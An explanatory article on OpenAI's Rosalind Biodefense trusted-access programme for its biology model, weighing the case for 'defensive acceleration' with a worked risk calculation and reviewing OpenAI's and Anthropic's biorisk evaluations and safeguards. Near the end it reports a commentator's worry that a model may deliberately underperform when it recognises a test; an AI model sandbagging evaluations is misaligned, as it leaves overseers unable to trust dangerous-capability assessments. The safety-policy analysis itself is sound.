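# Rosalind Biodefense and the case for giving defenders a stronger biology AI

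## What Rosalind Biodefense is

Rosalind Biodefense is a programme in which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, pays for selected organisations to use GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biology that is not available to the public. The organisations are meant to use it for biodefense, which is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. OpenAI launched the programme on 29 May 2026 and opened the model to selected US government teams and allied partners the same day.

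OpenAI calls the approach "defensive acceleration", which means making sure that advanced AI gives a real advantage to the people who build society's defences. OpenAI's public models decline some advanced biology questions because a malicious user might misuse the answers. The programme gives a few vetted organisations a model that declines far fewer of them. This kind of arrangement is usually called trusted access. The developer releases a model only to organisations it has vetted, attaches conditions, and can revoke access.

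### The two tracks

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, contains two offers. In one, OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of defensive tools and gives them what it calls launch support. The intended areas were epidemiological modelling (calculating how a disease will spread), early detection, screening, general preparedness, and non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures such as masks and ventilation that slow an outbreak without drugs).

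The other offer is for government and allied teams whose public-health or biodefense missions OpenAI has approved. They may use the model for early warning, planning outbreak responses, diagnostics and developing medical countermeasures. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic, such as a home Covid-19 test, used against a biological threat.

Strictly, the name Rosalind Biodefense refers only to the developers' offer. But the two offers were announced together under the heading of defensive acceleration, and Buntz (2026) treated them as two tracks of one effort in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, a report for the trade magazine R&D World.

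OpenAI sponsors developers by giving them free use of the model's API, according to its application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. An API lets other software send requests to a model, so the offer suits teams that want to build tools on GPT-Rosalind better than teams that only want to ask it questions. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and small or mid-sized companies from any country may apply. Applicants must explain what problem they are tackling, why AI helps with it, what success would look like and how they will work responsibly. They also submit a budget, with a rough idea of what they could do at different levels of funding. OpenAI reviews proposals as they come in and gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects.

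OpenAI also wants every project to aim at licensing or distributing its results "for maximal public benefit", and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. That condition suits a model of how influenza spreads through a city, but it may suit other defensive work less well. For example, a group that builds a system for catching dangerous orders has reasons to keep some of its methods private. A team could raise this problem in the application form, which has separate sections on biosecurity and on security controls.

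The government track grew out of OpenAI's existing relationships. Buntz lists a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department, deployments at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and a deal to distribute OpenAI's models through Amazon's government cloud service. OpenAI told him on background that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the new approach and was moving to bring in public health agencies.

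The launch came a little over a week after President Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up a government process for reviewing the most powerful AI models before release. OpenAI was therefore, as Buntz put it, setting its own terms for early government access in biology. Trump's budget request for 2027 also proposed cutting $356 million from the federal office for preparedness and response and abolishing a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, although it spared the work on medical countermeasures and the national stockpile.

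### The first partners

Fourth Eon Biosecurity is the partner whose work OpenAI described under the developer track. It builds systems for synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Laboratories routinely buy such DNA from specialised manufacturers. For example, when a university group orders the gene that makes a jellyfish glow green, a standard marker in biology, the manufacturer compares the sequence with a set of sequences of concern, finds no match, confirms that the group exists and ships the order. Fourth Eon works on function-based screening, with which it aims to assess what the ordered DNA would do, so that the check also covers novel designs. Its co-founder Gary Abel said the company was excited to test GPT-Rosalind in software that analyses sequences and writes detailed threat assessments.

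SecureDNA, a non-profit that offers screening to DNA manufacturers, may also have taken part from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* names it as a user of the model alongside Fourth Eon, but the only screening project OpenAI itself describes is Fourth Eon's.

OpenAI introduced the other three partners under the government heading, though only one, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a government laboratory. It combines AI, supercomputers, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate medical countermeasures for emerging threats. Such projects produce many candidate molecules but can make and test only a few. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining how AI tools could help scientists interpret complex data, pick stronger candidates and connect a molecule's design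 with its simulation and experimental results.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre in Maryland that does much of its work for the US government, intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for protein engineering. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and small changes to an enzyme can make it work better, worse or differently. The laboratory wants to sort through the resulting variants faster, to help develop treatments and countermeasures and to characterise emerging biological threats.

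The last of the four is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, or CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development. Its 100 Days Mission is to have a vaccine ready within about a hundred days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Buntz reports that CEPI was applying the model to vaccine development against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization had declared that outbreak a public health emergency on 17 May, twelve days before OpenAI's launch, and no licensed vaccine existed for the strain.

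Most of these statements describe plans. Fourth Eon was about to test the model, Livermore was examining what such tools could do, and Johns Hopkins intended to integrate the model. The launch is good evidence of what serious institutions thought worth trying, but it provides very little evidence about whether it would work.

### What GPT-Rosalind is

GPT-Rosalind is a language model of the same family as those behind ChatGPT, with additional training in the life sciences. OpenAI named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped to reveal the structure of DNA. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. This makes it different from a specialised program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A scientist can ask GPT-Rosalind a question in ordinary language, and the model can search the literature, query databases, write and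 run analysis code, and call on specialised programs. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* recommends it mainly for the early stages of research, when scientists are still choosing what to study and forming hypotheses.

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* includes a demonstration in which a scientist studies records of tumour DNA from patients' blood. The system turns the records into an interactive notebook and highlights recurring alterations. It then adds published evidence on drugs that target one of these mutations and on how tumours become resistant to them. The scientist can see the mutation's location in a three-dimensional view of the protein, and ends up with a list of options for follow-up and a record of each step for an expert to check.

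Many of the tools used in that demonstration are available to anyone. Every user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can use the add-ons that connect a model to biological databases and run standard analyses. The add-ons also work with OpenAI's public models. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's research lead for life sciences, told R&D World that GPT-Rosalind interprets results with deeper knowledge of biochemistry, "but the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5", which was then OpenAI's flagship public model.

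OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the version released a few days after the biodefense launch, gives the fullest account of what vetted users get that the public does not. OpenAI made this version by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. It scored somewhat higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own biology research tests and has comparable abilities outside biology. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology, which is a little surprising for a model now offered for pandemic preparedness. This is probably because the company built GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery and extended it to biodefense afterwards.

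The larger difference is in what the model will answer. Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a manual on how locks work helps both locksmiths and burglars. Much advanced biology is dual-use, and a developer that cannot tell who is asking has two main ways to be careful. It can train the model itself to decline certain requests, which is a model-level refusal, or it can run a separate program, a system-level classifier, that checks requests and answers and can block them. For example, the maker of a homework helper for schoolchildren might train the model to decline when a pupil asks for a whole essay. It might also install a filter that reads every reply and blocks any that looks like a finished essay, even if a pupil has persuaded the model to write it.

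OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but to keep refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run the automated monitors it uses on its widely available models, which block unsafe answers as the model produces them. Classifiers still look for signs of misuse, but only to flag activity for later review. OpenAI therefore describes trusted access as the primary safeguard, which means safety depends mostly on choosing the right users.

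Despite these restrictions, the model has the same danger rating as its public counterpart. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, and the ratings depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. Suppose a hundred novices try to bake a sourdough loaf with cookbooks and the internet, and fifty succeed. Another hundred have the same resources plus an AI model, and sixty succeed. The uplift is ten loaves in a hundred. Counting all sixty would greatly overstate the model's contribution, because fifty would have succeeded without it.

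In biology, a model reaches the level called High when it could meaningfully help novices with basic training create known biological threats. It reaches the next level, Critical, when it could help an expert create a novel severe threat, or could do all the work of creating a threat without human involvement.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. It later did the same for GPT-5.5 and then for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it placed below Critical. OpenAI therefore puts the public model, GPT-5.5, and the restricted model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in the same capability category, and they differ mainly in their safeguards.

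### Releases from April to November 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model on 16 April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply for access. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. Los Alamos National Laboratory was exploring the design of proteins and catalysts with OpenAI's help. The announcement dealt mostly with the ten to fifteen years it takes to get a new drug from the choice of a biological target to approval, and hardly mentioned biodefense. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) likewise focused on faster research for scientists overwhelmed by data.

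The biodefense launch followed six weeks later, on 29 May, so the first partners signed up while the April model was current. OpenAI released version 5.5 five days later, on 3 June, and opened applications, previously limited to American customers, to eligible organisations anywhere. Those without a large corporate contract could now work in an environment that OpenAI managed. To mark the change, OpenAI highlighted one customer, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

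On 11 September GPT-Rosalind left its trial phase, which OpenAI calls a research preview, and became generally available. This meant that eligible organisations could use it through trusted access; ordinary ChatGPT subscribers still could not. Published prices took effect on 5 October, making it possible to calculate how much a sponsored biodefense developer's free access was worth.

On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a second scheme for free use, the Rosalind Academic Plan. It sponsors access for eligible laboratories at American universities and is not specific to biodefense. The plan does not include API access, so a university group that wants to build a screening or forecasting tool on the model would need another route, and Rosalind Biodefense is the obvious one.

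OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for the next version, on 30 October. Customers know this version as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. By late November, OpenAI was offering it to a limited set of approved organisations, which could keep using version 5.5 for work already under way. By then it had also divided access to the whole Rosalind family into two tiers with different safeguards. Its help page lists no separate arrangement for biodefense partners.

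There has been little news of the biodefense programme itself since the launch. OpenAI's action plan for the field, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, describes GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense as the first implementation of a broader strategy. OpenAI expects them to generate evidence on how AI can strengthen biological resilience. In November 2026, OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, still listed the programme, with a focus on early detection, preparedness, diagnostics, response and medical countermeasures. The page listed no biodefense partners beyond those named in May.

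## OpenAI's argument, premise by premise

OpenAI did not write its case for Rosalind Biodefense as a formal argument. But the launch announcement and the action plan that OpenAI published six days later, on 4 June 2026, contain all the parts of one. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming able to help people cause biological harm, and this ability will spread whatever OpenAI does.
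2. Defenders lack something that a strong biology model can supply.
3. OpenAI can confine access to those defenders.
4. The gain for defence will be larger than the added risk, and will come sooner.

OpenAI concludes that it should give vetted defenders GPT-Rosalind and keep the model from the general public.

If a biology model did not help defenders, the programme would add risk without any benefit. If access leaked widely, the programme would amount to a public release. The claim that dangerous abilities will spread mainly explains the urgency. If they were not going to spread, OpenAI could protect people from misuse by keeping the model to itself, although a stronger defence would still help against natural disease.

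### What OpenAI argues for and what it assumes

OpenAI does argue that AI can help people cause biological harm. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), written a year before the biodefense programme, warned that the company's coming models might help people with minimal expertise to recreate known threats and highly skilled people to make biological weapons. OpenAI based this warning on its own evaluations, which it acknowledged rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and cannot definitively predict what would happen in the real world. It also noted that an attacker would still need laboratories and materials, though it did not consider these barriers absolute.

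OpenAI gives much less support for the claim that the ability will spread anyway. It writes in the action plan that "we expect these capabilities to continue diffusing across the ecosystem", and in the 2025 post that "not all organizations will take the same precautions". Both statements are plausible, but OpenAI does not estimate how quickly less careful developers will catch up, or how much of the spread comes from its own products. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, is in the same danger category as GPT-Rosalind. To the extent that OpenAI's releases cause the spread, OpenAI could slow it, so the claim that the ability will spread "whatever OpenAI does" is too strong.

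A more general argument for the same premise is the "technology completion conjecture", which Anders Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*. It holds that if science and technology continue, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Sandberg reviews attempts to stop technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none of the bans was completely effective. Bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Training a strong AI model takes enormous data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but demand is intense and many companies compete to meet it, which makes a ban harder to sustain. Sandberg's survey therefore supports the view that the ability will spread eventually, but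 it is little help in judging whether that will take one year or ten, which is what matters for a plan that depends on a head start.

OpenAI wrote at the launch that defenders "need equally powerful tools". It named the kinds of work that AI might speed up or improve, including reviewing literature, designing protocols, combining data sets, running simulations and supporting decisions. A good model would probably help with at least some of them, but OpenAI does not show that these tasks are what holds defenders back. In its own action plan, it concedes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public trust. If a lack of factories is delaying a vaccine, a faster literature review will not bring it any sooner. It is also not obvious that defenders need a tool as powerful as the attacker's, or even of the same kind, just as a household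 worried about crowbars usually buys a better lock.

To support its claim that it can confine access, OpenAI describes the controls that come with trusted access. The 2025 post had already promised vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" on this basis. But neither the post nor the action plan reports how often vetting or monitoring fails. Still, an occasional leak would matter little if the person who gained access learned nothing they could not have learned from public models.

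OpenAI mostly assumes that defence will gain more than attack. It comes closest to stating this in the action plan, where it writes that societies will need to use these capabilities to strengthen preparedness "faster than they increase risk". That is a requirement, though it could easily be misread as a forecast. OpenAI says it wants to build the best defensive applications "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm", but gives no figures for the chance of an attack, the harm one would do, or the time needed to build the defences. Some biosecurity researchers would not accept the premise without such figures. Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, argues that biology favours attackers to begin with, so technology that helps both sides equally is not enough.

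### The June 2026 action plan

The plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, turns the argument into five actions.

The first is to equip defenders through trusted access. For government teams, OpenAI says the work should be limited to bounded projects and authorised users, with experts reviewing the scientific output. The second is to accelerate medical countermeasures. OpenAI wants to work on projects where expert partners can check and develop the model's suggestions, and it asks governments to choose priority threats, pay for testing and strengthen manufacturing.

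The third action is to build early-warning systems. These might use metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a town's sewage, instead of testing for one disease at a time. An AI system could then flag unusual patterns and compare them with hospital and farm reports. In a footnote to this action, OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new and dangerous properties) from the approved uses.

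The fourth covers diagnostics, preparedness and response, from planning exercises to better respirators and cleaner indoor air. The fifth is to measure impact, risk and resilience. OpenAI says evaluation must cover both where models could increase misuse and where experts using AI actually improve defence. It promises to publish high-level findings where doing so would not create a hazard.

This last action suggests that OpenAI does not yet know whether the defensive gain exceeds the added risk. OpenAI is treating the fourth premise as a hypothesis and the programme as part of the experiment. That seems right, but it means asking partners and the public to accept some risk before the results are in.

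OpenAI also wrote that success "means more than better AI models or new programs", and it listed the outcomes by which to judge its work: stronger institutions, faster scientific response, more effective countermeasures, earlier warning and a better-prepared world. This standard is demanding because it calls for results such as a health department using the model to spot an outbreak a week earlier, rather than a higher score on a biology benchmark or a longer list of partners.

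The standard is also hard to apply. The plan contains no deadlines, budgets or numerical targets, so it sets no date by which OpenAI could be judged to have failed. Many of the outcomes also depend on others, including governments, which would have to fund the testing sites, reform their purchasing rules and build spare manufacturing capacity. OpenAI would therefore be one of many organisations with a claim to credit for any improvement in preparedness, and it could reasonably attribute a lack of improvement to things outside its control.

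### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind the programme dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. This is the idea that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

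Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) goes through Bostrom's passage almost line by line. For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons. OpenAI's action plan covers nearly the same list. Bostrom called advances that help offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective" unless responsible countries make them, in which case they are an advantage. He added that neutral advances can still reduce the threat from natural hazards. Both points matter for GPT-Rosalind, a dual-use model that OpenAI hopes will favour defenders because it chooses who gets access.

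Nielsen himself doubts that the category is clear enough to guide funding. Well-informed people disagree about whether a missile shield is defensive, because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who denies it to the other side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive overall. He suggests that independent evaluators from different backgrounds should keep re-examining whether a line of work reduces risk. In its plan, OpenAI promises to keep supporting outside evaluations, which partly meets this suggestion.

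In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a more practical proposal for governments, funders and companies. Their model was clean energy, where decades of support sped up the development of technologies that could replace fossil fuels. They distinguished between safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies, which protect against it from outside, and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. For a car, these might be a speed limiter, a crash barrier and a train. In biology, synthesis screening makes the trade in custom DNA safer, while a vaccine protects people regardless of what happens in that trade. The approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

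Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, says in his chapter that accelerating a protective technology is likely to work when the technology acts directly on the problem, as a seat belt does. He is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good and bad. GPT-Rosalind is close to being one. It can help design a vaccine study, but it can also help with many other things, and OpenAI cannot foresee them all. By Sandberg's criteria, the screening software that Fourth Eon wants to build with the model is a better candidate for acceleration than the model itself.

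The phrase "defensive acceleration" also predates OpenAI's programme. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He said the d could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and acknowledged that the idea drew on differential technology development. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, then took up the idea and described defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology". The incubator launched a programme for companies building such technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin in 2024.

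Buterin wanted a world that resists airborne disease by default. It would have cleaner indoor air, cheap tests, early detection from open data, and vaccines that people around the world could make locally and check for themselves, all within a month of a pandemic starting. Balvi, a fund he described in the essay, required its projects to be open source, so anyone could inspect and reuse the designs.

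OpenAI shares most of these goals but almost none of the method. Buterin complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He wrote this two and a half years before Rosalind Biodefense, but a programme in which one company privately decides who counts as a defender is at least a mild case of what worried him. OpenAI could answer that it prioritises projects with wide public benefit, so the results spread even though the model stays closed. That answer is fair for a project that gives away its software, but weaker for one whose results stay inside a government laboratory.

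### Building a defence, lending a tool and withholding a tool

People use "defensive acceleration" for at least three different policies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. By analogy, a town that fears someone will dig through its levee could build the levee higher, lend its repair crew an excavator before anyone else in the region has one, or stop the local hire shop from renting excavators to strangers.

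Building the levee corresponds to building defensive technology first, which is what Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin mainly had in mind. An air filter or a vaccine protects people directly and is usually hard to do much harm with.

Lending the excavator corresponds to giving defenders GPT-Rosalind. The loan protects nobody until the crew has built something, and how much it helps depends on whether digging was holding the crew up. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report on cybersecurity from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls this kind of policy "differential access" and describes three versions. "Promote Access" encourages wide use of lower-risk capabilities, "Manage Access" combines restrictions with active support for chosen defenders, and "Deny by Default" reserves the riskiest capabilities for a select few. Rosalind Biodefense looks most like managed access, since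 OpenAI restricts the model and also pays for some defenders to use it. Differential access has become a fairly common proposal in biology too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, lists privileged access to frontier models among the proposed priorities, along with pathogen surveillance and automated screening.

Closing the hire shop corresponds to withholding the model from the public. This may keep attackers from getting help, but it builds no defences and also shuts out honest people who could use the model. An article in Lawfare about restricting AI models with hacking abilities illustrates this with China's experience of Covid-19. China's restrictions kept the virus out for about two years, but the country did not use enough of that time to prepare. Its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions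 ended, a wave of deaths followed.

OpenAI's programme combines all three policies. The withholding is in place and the lending has begun, but the defences, the part that would protect people in an outbreak, are still mostly plans.

OpenAI also has to decide how widely to share its models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), another paper on cybersecurity, points out that a fully closed model can lower the risk of misuse but limits the defensive benefit and leaves it dependent on the vendor's private decisions. A widely available model helps more defenders work faster but may also make attacks cheaper. OpenAI has chosen different levels of access for different fields. Its cyber programme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is subtitled "An action plan for democratizing AI-powered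 cyber defense". The biology plan does not talk about democratization, and OpenAI described the work of only four partners at launch. The company probably thinks the worst biological misuse would be much harder to undo than the worst cyber misuse.

### A test for the trade-off

The fourth premise compares a benefit with a risk, so it helps to write the comparison down. Let p be the chance of a deliberate biological attack in a given year, and let H be the harm an attack would do on average, counted in deaths. Multiplying them gives the expected harm per year. If p0 and H0 are the values without the access programme, and p1 and H1 are the values with it, then access helps when

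p1 × H1 < p0 × H0.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year and that an attack would kill a million people. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that access raises the chance of an attack by 2 percent, from 1 percent to 1.02 percent. If defences stayed the same, expected deaths would rise to 10,200 a year. Access reduces expected deaths if the defences it produces cut the deaths per attack by more than about 1.96 percent, to below about 980,400.

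If access raises the chance of an attack by a fraction r, the harm per attack must fall by more than r / (1 + r) for expected harm to fall. The two percentages are nearly equal for small increases, but if access doubled the chance of an attack, defenders would need to cut the harm per attack by more than half.

The premises about spread and confinement are both reasons to think that r is small. If attackers will soon get similar help elsewhere, or cannot get into the programme, giving the model to defenders adds little to the attackers' chances. The size of r also depends on what p0 stands for. OpenAI was already supplying GPT-Rosalind to drug companies when it launched the biodefense programme, so a few more vetted users probably add little risk. Someone asking whether OpenAI should have built the model at all would compare today's world with one without it, and might get a larger r.

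Access could also lower p. A better synthesis screening system might stop an attack before it began, and a country with good defences might be a less tempting target. The programme would then pass even if the harm per attack did not change.

The calculation so far leaves out natural outbreaks, which OpenAI explicitly counts as biological threats. Better defence makes these outbreaks less deadly, and misuse doesn't affect them. Suppose natural outbreaks kill an average of 40,000 people a year, which is again an invented figure, and the programme makes every outbreak, natural or deliberate, 1 percent less deadly. Expected deaths from attacks rise from 10,000 to 10,098 a year, but expected deaths from natural outbreaks fall by 400, so the programme saves about 300 lives a year overall.

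The table shows the improvement in defence needed to break even, assuming the improvement reduces the harm from natural and deliberate outbreaks by the same percentage. All the figures are illustrative.

| Access raises the chance of an attack by | Attacks only | Natural outbreaks do 4 times the expected harm of attacks | Attacks do 25 times the expected harm of natural outbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
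| 2% | 1.96% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 16.7% | 49.0% |

The programme is much easier to justify if natural outbreaks account for most of the expected harm. If attacks account for most of it, natural outbreaks barely affect whether the programme is justified. So someone who thinks of biological risk mainly as the next influenza or Ebola will find OpenAI's case fairly easy to accept, while someone who worries mainly about an engineered pandemic that could kill hundreds of millions will care almost entirely about r.

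The assumption of equal improvement also overstates the benefits of some projects. A vaccine against one strain of Ebola would help a lot against that strain but probably not at all against an attack with something else. Cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, whatever its origin. Better defences would also reduce the harm from accidental laboratory releases, though more laboratory work might make those releases more frequent.

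OpenAI's argument also requires defences to improve soon enough. In the attack-only example, the programme adds 200 expected deaths a year from the start. If new defences eventually make attacks 3 percent less deadly, expected deaths fall to 106 a year below the original level. Over a decade, the programme would reduce expected deaths by about 140 if the defences were ready after three years, but increase them by 470 if they took five.

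Nobody will ever measure p well enough to run this test directly. Deliberate attacks are so rare that a change in their likelihood from 1 percent to 1.02 percent a year would be undetectable. Anyone judging the programme has to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on how much AI helps novices and records of how quickly defenders get results. The test also compares the programme only with doing nothing. OpenAI's money and attention might do more good if they went to something like air filters, which protect people from disease without helping attackers.

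## What OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of

The premise that AI is becoming able to help people cause biological harm rests heavily on statements by the companies that build the models. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both warned since 2025 that their own products might give such help. The exact wording matters because headline writers can easily change a company's "might" to "can".

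### OpenAI's warnings, June 2025 to November 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach the High level in biology, and that current models, such as the reasoning model o3, were still below it. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. He was worried about people copying threats that experts already understood, and said AI could not yet help create completely unknown ones.

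The forecast mattered because OpenAI's own rules bar it from releasing a model that reaches High until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI also wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before choosing its safeguards, which committed it to acting on incomplete evidence.

A month later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent as High, although "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was somewhat better. A series of small improvements could bring a model to High even if no single one looked important.

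Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, perhaps by reducing days of research to minutes. But it got details wrong in ways that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars, and a beginner would still have needed practical skills and judgement. A separate group of experts tested whether the model could help to design new threats, and found that it did not help significantly more than existing resources. OpenAI could not show from these assessments whether the agent was dangerous or safe.

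"Treated as High" is therefore a decision about safeguards. Suppose a dairy gets an unclear test result and must decide whether to recall a batch of milk. The recall would cost $50,000, and a contaminated batch would do $2 million of harm, so a recall makes sense if the chance of contamination is above 2.5 percent. Someone who knows only that the dairy recalled the milk can infer that it put the chance above 2.5 percent, but the milk may well have been fine. Similarly, a pandemic would do so much harm that even a small chance that a model could help a novice cause one justifies strict safeguards, so an AI company's decision to adopt them is little evidence of how large that chance is.

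OpenAI's staff did not always distinguish between these two things. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that "we can't say for sure" that the agent could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Both statements fit the system card. But Barak also wrote that it was "definitely not true" any more that models only provide what a search engine could find, and that "the risk is very real". The specialists' findings support the point about search engines fairly well, at least for users with laboratory experience, but give weaker support to the idea that novices had become dangerous.

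OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for GPT-5, its next flagship model. In July 2026, a year after the agent's launch, OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI "determined" that both models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. This is a firmer claim than before, when OpenAI said that it would act as if its models had the ability.

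The change seems more likely to reflect a gradual growth in OpenAI's confidence, over sixteen months of models near or above the line, than a sudden jump in ability. Mowshowitz notes that results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests "regressed slightly", and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, found no "distinct step change" in biology.

OpenAI rates both new models as Critical in cybersecurity but below Critical in biology, where that level is for novel severe threats or full automation. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of Astra without safeguards. They asked deliberately simple, open-ended questions, as a beginner looking for dangerous ideas might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces their verdict that the model "shows weakness" on such questions and struggles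 to combine known concepts into anything new. This is reassuring about beginners who lack ideas, but the exercise did not test what an expert with a good idea could do with the model's help. OpenAI also tried Astra on a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, and acknowledged that it had not yet decided what result would be concerning. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't", and worries that a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

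### Anthropic's stricter protections

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution two months before OpenAI, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold is close to OpenAI's High but covers more kinds of weapon.

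Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an article by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research group Epoch AI. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Anthropic's chief scientist thought the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists create biological weapons or engineer a pandemic.

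ASL-3 requires much more than training a model to refuse. In a later risk report, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Staff also investigate threats and respond quickly to new ones. Anthropic must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model on their own computers without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring.

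Anthropic later became more confident that the danger was real. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its assessment, the company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the general public, had "likely crossed" the threshold for helping non-experts produce known weapons. The model could save even experts substantial time. But Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from such weapons at "very low but not negligible". Both can be true because the threshold is about what a model can do, while the risk also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and what else an attacker would need.

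To err on the side of caution, Anthropic launched its next public model, Claude Fable 5, "with almost all biology queries blocked". It explained that capable people with bad intentions can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic added that unrestricted access to the strongest models could speed those programmes up.

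In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that tests had clearly shown the company's 2025 models, including Opus 4, to be well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It said that for today's models, "the evidence is no longer certain".

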